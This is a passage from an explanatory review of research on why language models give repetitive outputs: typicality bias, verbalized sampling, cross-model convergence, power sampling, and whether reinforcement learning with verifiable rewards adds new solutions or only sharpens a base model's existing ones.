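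This supports the theory, but equally correct replies can differ in quality. Clear writing might be both more probable and more helpful, in which case α would partly measure real quality. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the probability of the whole reply, so we can't put 0.57 into the formula to find out how much a model has sharpened.

Their own results suggest that typicality bias in preference data is only part of the cause. They measured the diversity of poems from a 70-billion-parameter model at several stages of training, on a scale where 100% is the maximum. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, and then to 10.8% after preference training. More than two-thirds of the total loss therefore happened before preference training. Hou and Tang likewise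 found strong defaults in a smaller model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. The fixed markers that chat systems put around each message may also contribute. Yun, An and colleagues report in *The Price of Format* that these markers narrow the output even at high sampling temperatures.

### Asking for more than one answer

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no retraining. The user asks for five jokes and their probabilities instead of one joke. A model that always gives the most typical response will repeat the same joke when asked for one, but the typical response to a request for a probability distribution contains several different jokes.

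In creative writing, it increased an automatic measure of diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. After preference training, the 70-billion-parameter model kept about 67% of the base model's diversity with this method, compared with 24% when asked for one poem at a time. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
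|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for five at once. Asking for probabilities seems to have mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a prompt that asks for all the answers. On simple questions with a limit of 100 answers, GPT-4o reached 93% coverage with the simpler prompt and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

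If the default depends on the order of the prompt, changing that order should work better than asking for variety. Hou and Tang tested this with a measure they call breadth. For a puzzle with B solutions, where q is the share of valid answers that give a particular solution,

breadth = 1 / (B × the sum of q² over all solutions).

Breadth is 100% if a model gives every solution equally often. If it divides its answers equally between two of four solutions, breadth is 1/(4 × 0.5), or 50%.

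On the symbolic puzzles, randomly relabelling the values and shuffling the facts before each request raised breadth by 28 to 43 points. Telling a model to choose a solution at random changed breadth by between −3 and +2 points. In the three models where the researchers also tried verbalized sampling, randomising the prompt raised breadth by 23 to 24 points more than verbalized sampling did. On the house puzzles, randomising the prompt did better in two of four models, and the difference was unclear in the other two.

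Randomising the order is therefore the better-supported remedy when a prompt contains options or constraints to shuffle, but it can't do much for a prompt like "tell me a joke about coffee", which has nothing to shuffle.

### Whether different models give the same answers

Shared defaults would matter more if they also occurred in ordinary requests, because a user would then learn little from consulting a second model. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chats and had models answer 100 of them, 50 times each. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning by comparing their embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

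When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same nine-word motto for a social media page. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their answers appeared to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers.

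Jiang and colleagues used answers to different requests as a baseline, and these had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy, since any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. They instead compared answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as one metaphor that likens time to a river and another that likens it to a thief. These had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original data, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence therefore remains, but less than the first comparison suggested.

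The description of two groups was also wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparison in each of 2,150 metaphors for time written by 43 of the original models. Rivers appeared in 90% of them. Of the many other ideas, the most common was a thief, which appeared in only 4.5%, and weaving appeared in about 3%. One answer therefore dominated, which is closer to what Hou and Tang found in puzzles. But time was among the least diverse of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Across those topics, the most common idea made up an average of 48% of the answers they could classify, and prompts that asked for something unusual reduced this to about 34%.

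People have also long compared time to a river, so models may be reproducing what people write. Neither study has human answers to test this against. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from online workers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Puzzles provide better evidence because researchers can calculate how often two models would agree by chance. Hou and Tang also cite a 2026 study by Zihao Wang, Francesco Insulla and Andrea Montanari, which used puzzles with three to eight solutions. The models' solutions were less diverse than people's and more alike from one model to another.

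### Whether the likeliest output is the best

Typicality bias pushes a model towards outputs to which it already assigns high probability, but in machine translation the most probable output was often useless. Translation systems usually relied on beam search, which builds a translation one token at a time and keeps only the few most probable beginnings. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a search that always finds the most probable output. For more than half of the sentences in a standard English-German test, that output was empty.

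This again happens because each extra token lowers an output's probability. If a good translation has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 60%, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 27,000. A system that gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to stopping before the first word therefore ranks the empty output higher. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, shows that quality peaked when beam search kept 10 partial translations. When it kept more, it found translations with higher probabilities, but they were too short, so the systems worked partly because their search missed the outputs they ranked highest.

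Later work on reasoning seems to suggest the opposite. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to improve a base model's answers by favouring those to which the model already assigned high probability. They aim to sample from the power distribution, which is computed by raising the probability of every complete output to a power α and rescaling the results to sum to 1. This is the same operation as the sharpening in the typicality argument.

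Lowering the temperature may look equivalent, but it sharpens each token separately. Suppose a model has three possible answers. One starts with "A" and has a probability of 40%, and two start with "B" and have 30% each. With α = 4, the power distribution gives the "A" answer

0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴) = 61%.

The model first chooses between "A" at 40% and "B" at 60%. At the corresponding low temperature, it picks "A" with a probability of 0.4⁴/(0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴), or 16%. The most probable complete answer becomes the least probable because "B" leads to two answers, whose probabilities are combined at the first step.

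Nobody can compute the power distribution directly for long texts, because that would mean adding up every possible output. Karan and Du approximate it by revising a draft:

1. Extend the draft by a block of 192 tokens.
2. Pick a random position in the draft and generate a new version of everything after it.
3. Accept or reject the new version at random, with better odds if it is more probable under the power distribution. The odds also correct for how easily the model generates each version.
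4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

They compared this with ordinary sampling and with models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The figures are percentages of problems solved with one final answer:

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
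| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, coding | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, maths | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, coding | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on maths for the Qwen model and beat it elsewhere in the table. But low temperature alone accounted for most of the improvement, and power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The largest win, in the last row, is the least informative because reinforcement learning had made that model worse at coding.

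*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that this sampler and two later ones don't reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. In practice, they keep the most probable candidates and drop the others. A much simpler method largely reproduced the gains of one of the later samplers. It generates several answers in parallel and periodically replaces the less probable drafts with copies of the most probable ones.

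Talwar and colleagues also fine-tuned models to match the power distribution much more closely. This beat low-temperature sampling only when the base model was already reasonably good at the task, and the gains were noisy. The benefit therefore seems to come from choosing among probable answers the model has sampled, rather than from the power distribution itself. That may also be why the method avoids the failure in translation. An empty answer can be more probable than any particular long solution and still almost never appear among the samples.

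Sharpening can also favour a wrong answer when the right one has many derivations. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer by six derivations with a probability of 10% each, and a wrong answer by a single derivation with a probability of 40%. The correct answer has a total probability of 60% and would win a majority vote over many samples. Sharpening with α = 4 raises each derivation's probability to the fourth power and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the wrong derivation 98%. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) studies this kind of conflict between sharpening and methods that combine many samples. It points out that we can know a correct derivation is reachable without knowing how the probability is spread over derivations or answers.

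### Whether reinforcement learning adds solutions

If choosing among a base model's likely answers works nearly as well as reinforcement learning, perhaps the training mainly moves solutions up an ordering the base model already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

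The trained models did better than the base models with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, when both models had 128 samples per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of them than its trained version.

A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, while the trained model solves A in 90% and never solves B:

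| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. On AIME24, a mathematics competition, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model couldn't. Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base models had guessed their correct answers. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that one base model solved, 24 had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning.

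The training objective does not require this loss. If correct solutions get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, ideal training would multiply the probability of every correct solution by the same factor relative to the wrong ones. With a factor of 50, a problem that the base model solves 2% of the time would be solved about half of the time after training. No problem would become less likely to be solved, and the correct solutions would keep their order. The loss presumably arises because practical training uses a limited number of samples and one set of weights for all problems.

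Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve. As further evidence, they report that the base model gives high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although they checked only two problems. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did raise success rates for every number of samples. The largest models tested had 32 billion parameters, and the researchers leave open whether a model trained with much more reinforcement learning would overtake the base model.

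*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that pass@256 can fall even when a model has learned to solve new problems. It tracks individual problems during training and finds that some initially unsolvable ones become solvable while others stop being solvable. Restricting training updates to the group of problems with the lowest success rate raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

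Such problems are hard to learn from because the system earns a reward only if at least one sampled answer is correct. If a correct solution has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the system samples eight answers, all eight fail 99.9% of the time. They then get the same reward, so training does not favor any of them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training tasks can overcome this and take a model beyond what its base model can do.

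*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how practice on easier tasks could produce new solutions. If a model becomes more reliable at each step, it can complete long chains of steps that it previously almost never completed. Suppose a solution needs 30 steps and the model gets each one right half of the time. It succeeds about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, it succeeds about once in 24 attempts. Sampling the base model a few hundred times would almost certainly not have found the full solution, although it always had some probability and one could say that training only moved it up.

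The evidence from 2026 remains mixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the view that training reorders outputs: in its arithmetic experiments, RLVR changed the probabilities of outputs but not how the model internally represents reasoning errors. Talwar and colleagues found that modest fine-tuning towards the power distribution, which only sharpens the base model's preferences, can increase pass@k, so a higher pass@k doesn't prove that a model has learned a new kind of reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning mostly improves selection on tasks the base model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of the base model's ability.
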